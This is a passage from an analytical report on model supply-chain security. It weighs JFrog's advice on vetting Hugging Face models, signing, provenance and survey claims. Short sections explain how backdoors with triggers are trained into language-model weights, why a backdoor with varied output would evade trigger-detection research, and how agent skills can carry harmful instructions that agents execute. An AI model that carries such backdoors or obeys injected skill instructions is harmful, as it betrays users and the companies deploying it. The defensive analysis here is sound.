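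In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these repositories also offered safetensors versions, but those with only pickle files still had more than 400 million downloads a month in total. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of the popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of any age and the second only new ones, so the difference doesn't measure how much pickle use fell over those 15 months. It does suggest that people who publish new models have largely moved away from pickle, while older models remain in use. Some new pickle models are also popular, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

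### Backdoored weights

A safetensors file can still contain a harmful model. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a certain word or pattern, called a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is in the weights, which look like any other numbers, so a scanner that searches for code won't find it. Converting the model from pickle to safetensors doesn't remove it either.

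Neither piece of Menashe's 2024 advice covers models with backdoored weights, although he counts them as malicious in his teiss article. JFrog's scanner does look for backdoors that an attacker builds into a model's structure. Some formats store that structure in the file, where a scanner can inspect it. Backdoored weights are harder to find because a model with an ordinary structure can contain them.

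Researchers usually have to run a model to find a backdoor in it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes one way to do this. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, so the researchers prompt the model to reproduce some of its training data and search the output for possible triggers. They then test whether these change the model's internal activity in ways typical of a backdoor. The researchers recovered working triggers from several kinds of language model without knowing the trigger or its effect in advance. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code, with different mistakes each time, would be harder to find.

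## How Menashe and JFrog say companies should vet models

Scans and safe file formats do not show who made a model or whether somebody has changed it since. Menashe and JFrog therefore recommend further checks, from before a model enters the company until it is in use. Their advice comes from Menashe's Black Hat talk, his teiss article and JFrog's unsigned reports. One useful step comes mainly from other researchers.

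### From request to production

JFrog advises companies to route requests for models through a central internal store. If a data scientist wants an image-recognition model from Hugging Face, the store fetches it, keeps a copy and releases it only if it passes the company's rules. In its 2026 report, JFrog calls this best practice for packages and urges companies to extend it to model hubs. In teiss, Menashe also tells companies to supply dependencies, such as the PyTorch library, from trusted sources. For models from public hubs, he says developers should check the source and the risks of the file.

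Curation means checking outside components against rules before developers can download them. For this model, the company would start with the two checks from Menashe's talk, preferring safetensors and scanning any pickle file. JFrog's report adds a licence check, since some licences forbid commercial use.

A company can also refuse anything very new. JFrog's *AI Models Won't Pick Sides in the Security War* (2026) describes how the company's Curation product gives people more time to find problems in packages a customer doesn't already trust. A delay of a few days would have kept out the fake Llama models, which Hugging Face disabled on the day the first one appeared. The rule takes little work because nobody has to judge any code, but it is bad for urgent security fixes, which it would delay.

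Next, the company should fix the exact version it will use, because the owner can replace the files under an approved name, and Unit 42 showed that a stranger can sometimes take over the name itself. Each saved state of a Hugging Face repository has its own identifier, and a program that requests that identifier will not silently receive different files. Menashe's closing slide and his teiss article leave this step out. JFrog's report comes closest to recommending it, with approved lists that cover versions as well as models.

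In teiss, Menashe recommends signing new components early and then treating them as "immutable units". Nobody edits an approved model, and any change produces a new version that has to pass the checks again. This would make it much harder for his own "ML Worm" to spread, because it did so by altering models already in the company's registry.

He also wants companies to rescan an application automatically at each stage and block its release if a scan fails. Rescanning an unchanged file can help because scanners change. After Hugging Face updated PickleScan to handle broken files, for example, a second scan could catch a model that the first had missed.

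The last step is to restrict who may upload models or put them on a server. In his Black Hat talk for JFrog, Menashe equated permission to serve a model with permission to run code. Companies tend to restrict who can edit a pipeline, because a pipeline is obviously code, but ordinary users can often upload models. He told companies to turn on logins, check that their platform loads models in containers, and brief everyone who loads a model. Permission to serve a model does not amount to permission to run code if the server accepts only safetensors files and runs them with its own trusted code, but many servers accept more than that.

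All this makes the central store an attractive target. The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on JFrog's own product, Artifactory, between 15 August and 8 September. The attackers combined two flaws to become administrators of servers that companies ran themselves, sometimes in under five minutes, and then installed back doors. JFrog had already fixed both flaws, so the attacks worked only on servers that nobody had updated. Mascellino's *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes two flaws that let attackers falsify the data describing packages. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory during a security test in July.

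A company that sends every model through one store can enforce its rules in one place, but an attacker who controls the store can bypass them all. Signatures offer some protection because users can check a model without trusting the store, as long as the attacker can't sign models too.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, its maker computes a fingerprint of the files, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and cryptographically attaches their identity to it. The user then computes the fingerprint again. If it matches the signed one, the user knows who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since.

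Google has released a free library for signing models with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, through the Open Source Security Foundation. Google recommends using the library with Sigstore, a set of tools that ties a signature to an identity the signer already has, so that developers don't have to look after secret keys for years. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. Google wants developers to sign a model during training and to verify the signature when somebody uploads the model to a hub, chooses it for an application or uses it to train another model.

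A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A criminal can sign a malicious model, and an honest company can sign one without knowing that somebody poisoned its training data. Google's guarantee also assumes that nobody has compromised the systems where the training took place. In the LiteLLM attack, as JFrog describes it, the attackers compromised a security scanner that ran inside the project's build system and used it to steal the credentials for publishing new versions. An attacker with similar access to a system that signs models might obtain a genuine signature for a harmful one.

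Users also need to know whose signature to expect. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have added a valid signature under their own name, so checking signatures would have protected only users who required OpenAI's.

A signature covers only the finished files, while provenance also covers how they were made. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), guidance from Google Cloud's security office, recommends recording where a model came from, who trained or changed it, and which datasets and source code they used. Chuvakin argues that this matters more for models than for ordinary software, because a reviewer can read source code but nobody can review billions of weights by hand. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the record shows which models were trained on it.

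The guidance supports Menashe's advice to sign early, and it comes from a company that doesn't depend on JFrog's sales. It also goes further than Menashe, whose aim in teiss is to keep an application unchanged on its way to release. That aim doesn't address models that were already bad when they arrived. Provenance could help with those models, but it is hard to collect. Chuvakin notes that training often consists of improvised steps that nobody records centrally, and that tools for tracking versions of datasets are less mature than those for code. Developers also avoid security measures that are awkward to use.

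JFrog's 2026 survey suggests that signing is fairly common for ordinary software. 63% of respondents said their organisation signs the data about how it built a package, and the same share said it validates package signatures before publishing. On average, organisations followed 2.37 of the four practices listed. The question was about packages, so these figures don't show how many companies sign their models or check signatures on models they download.

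### What the 2026 survey found

Atomik Research ran the survey online for JFrog between 28 January and 13 February 2026. The 1,508 respondents worked in IT in eight countries, for organisations with at least 1,000 employees and 50 software developers, so the results do not cover small companies.

Asked how their organisation governs the use of models, 55% of respondents said it has an automated list of approved models, 41% said it keeps such a list by hand, and 3% said anyone can use any model. JFrog doubts that these lists offer much protection, and argues that a list is not a security control if nobody scans the models on it for malicious payloads or vulnerabilities.

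That is mostly right as a principle, though a list of names at least keeps out strangers' copies of well-known models. But the survey can't show how many companies have this problem, because respondents weren't asked whether anyone scans the models on the list. Some of the automated lists may well include scanning. JFrog also says the 495 malicious models on Hugging Face call the companies' claims into question. They would if companies had approved some of them, but JFrog gives no evidence that any company did.

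There are better reasons to be cautious about the answers. When Atomik asked about packages, 34% of respondents chose "a recommended policy", which JFrog interprets as an unenforced policy. The published answers on models include no such option, so a company with unenforced rules had no obvious answer to choose and may have been counted among those with a list. Respondents may also not know what their colleagues do. In the same survey, 64% of top executives said their organisation used seven or more programming languages, compared with 35% of staff without management duties. If they differ that much on something easy to count, their answers about model governance need checking too. The stated margin of error of three percentage points doesn't cover these mistakes.

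JFrog also misreports its headline finding by one percentage point. The figures for the two kinds of list add up to 96%, as the body of the report says, but the summary and JFrog's press release give 97%. JFrog seems to have mixed them up with the answers to a separate question about MCP servers, which do add up to 97%.

A more serious problem is the claim that 53% of organisations host models themselves and pull them from public hubs where JFrog found malicious ones. The 53% combines three answers about an organisation's main way of using models:

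| Main way of using models | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Commercial service over the internet | 43% |
| Own servers, proprietary trained models | 23% |
| Own servers, open models from hubs such as Hugging Face | 19% |
| Own servers, commercial models | 11% |
| No models | 4% |

Only the 19% clearly get their models mainly from public hubs. In *The Toolchain Is the Target*, Davis (2026), a security executive at JFrog, repeats the 53% as the share that pull models from these hubs. The share that download at least some open models could be well above 19%, because a company that mainly uses a commercial service may also download a few, and a "proprietary" model may have started as an open one. We can't tell from the survey what the true share is.

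JFrog sees another contradiction in the answers about provenance. While 59% of respondents claimed full visibility into the provenance of the software they run, 48% said they need a week or more to produce proof for a compliance audit of one application. JFrog concludes that many organisations have the data but can't easily use it. This is plausible, but the two figures are compatible because they add up to 107%, so as few as 7% of respondents may have given both answers. JFrog doesn't publish the actual overlap. The audits it names also cover much more than where software came from, including one for HIPAA, which concerns the privacy of American health records. Neither question was specifically about models.

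### Agent skills and MCP servers

By 2026, JFrog was applying the same argument to the tools AI systems use. An agent skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. An MCP server is a program that connects an AI assistant to tools, databases or files using a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. People download both from public sites, much as they download packages.

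JFrog began scanning two such sites, ClawHub and Skills.sh, in early 2026 and found 969 malicious skills. That is nearly twice the number of malicious models it found on Hugging Face in 2025, but we can't compare the rates because JFrog doesn't say how many skills it scanned or how often people installed the malicious ones. Safe file formats help less with skills than with models, because a skill without any code can still contain harmful instructions, and an agent with access to a company's files may carry them out.

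With MCP servers, JFrog has mainly reported accidental flaws. In 2025 it identified more than 20 critical flaws that let attackers run code, including CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote, a widely used connection program. A company could have approved that program before anyone discovered the flaw. This is a good argument for rescanning approved components. It is stronger than the argument about models because JFrog can point to a real component that became unsafe after people had come to rely on it.

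The survey figures are again less alarming than JFrog makes them sound. Its press release says that 18% of organisations have "zero governance" over MCP servers and the programs in which developers write code. In the report, that 18% includes only 2% with no rules for developer tools. Another 6% have rules they don't enforce, and 10% leave the decision to developers. Davis then adds the 10% to the 18%, counting it twice, to suggest that the ungoverned share is approaching a quarter. When Atomik asked about MCP servers specifically, 3% said anyone could use anything.

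### Whether companies need a platform

Menashe's main public comment on this was in JFrog's May 2026 press release. He said the real threat was attackers "hijacking our CI/CD pipelines and developer tools before code even exists". CI/CD pipelines are the automated systems that build, test and release software. He added that moving to "automated, platform-native governance" was no longer optional and was "the only way" to secure the AI systems that now help produce software. By "platform-native" he presumably means controls built into the system a company already uses to store and release software.

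The LiteLLM attack and the s1ngularity campaign are good evidence for his first point, since both began in a project's build system. But neither involved a malicious model, so his point is a reason to spend on build systems before models when money is short. His second point doesn't follow from these attacks. The s1ngularity attackers relied on a badly written script and excessive permissions, which the project could have fixed without buying anything.

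JFrog sells the approach that Menashe calls the only way. In the same press release, its chief executive calls for a "single source of truth" for models and agent skills and says JFrog was built to deliver it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the launch of JFrog's AI Catalog, a product for finding, governing and deploying models. In October 2026, JFrog (2026) announced AI-SEC, which is meant to control agents, skills and models from the developer's computer to the finished product. JFrog profits if companies believe that cheaper measures aren't enough, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

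Several cheap measures would stop or limit most of the known attacks that use code in model files. A company can accept only safetensors files, pin exact versions, and load unfamiliar models in an isolated environment with no stored credentials and no internet connection. In that environment, a reverse shell can't connect to the attacker, and there are no stored credentials to steal. The model-signing library, PickleScan and JFrog's scan results on Hugging Face are all free.

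These measures depend on people using them every time. The fake Privacy Filter would have got past a rule about file formats, and isolation would have protected only those who ran its script in the isolated environment. In a company with thousands of developers, some will skip the rules. Half of the survey's respondents said developers wait a week or more for approval of a new package, down from 68% a year earlier, and JFrog reasonably argues that long waits encourage people to go around the process. Central, automatic checks can be faster. They also record who has which model, which helps if a model turns out to be malicious.

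How useful this is depends on how many models a company uses. At the end of 2025, JFrog's cloud customers had about 44,000 Hugging Face files in 2,387 repositories, or roughly 18 per repository. A model often consists of several files, so the average repository probably held only a handful of models. The average npm repository held over 11,000 files. A security team can't check that many by hand, but it can examine five models carefully, load them in isolation and record their exact versions. This may stop being practical, since the number of Hugging Face files more than tripled in a year.

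A central platform can also check only what passes through it. JFrog advertises AI-SEC as a way for security teams to oversee AI components that controls on pipelines and registries "never reach", in effect admitting that its earlier products left a gap. A company with a few models would do better to start with safe formats, fixed versions and isolation. A large company with many teams has more reason to enforce rules centrally, but it could use another vendor's product or build its own from free tools.
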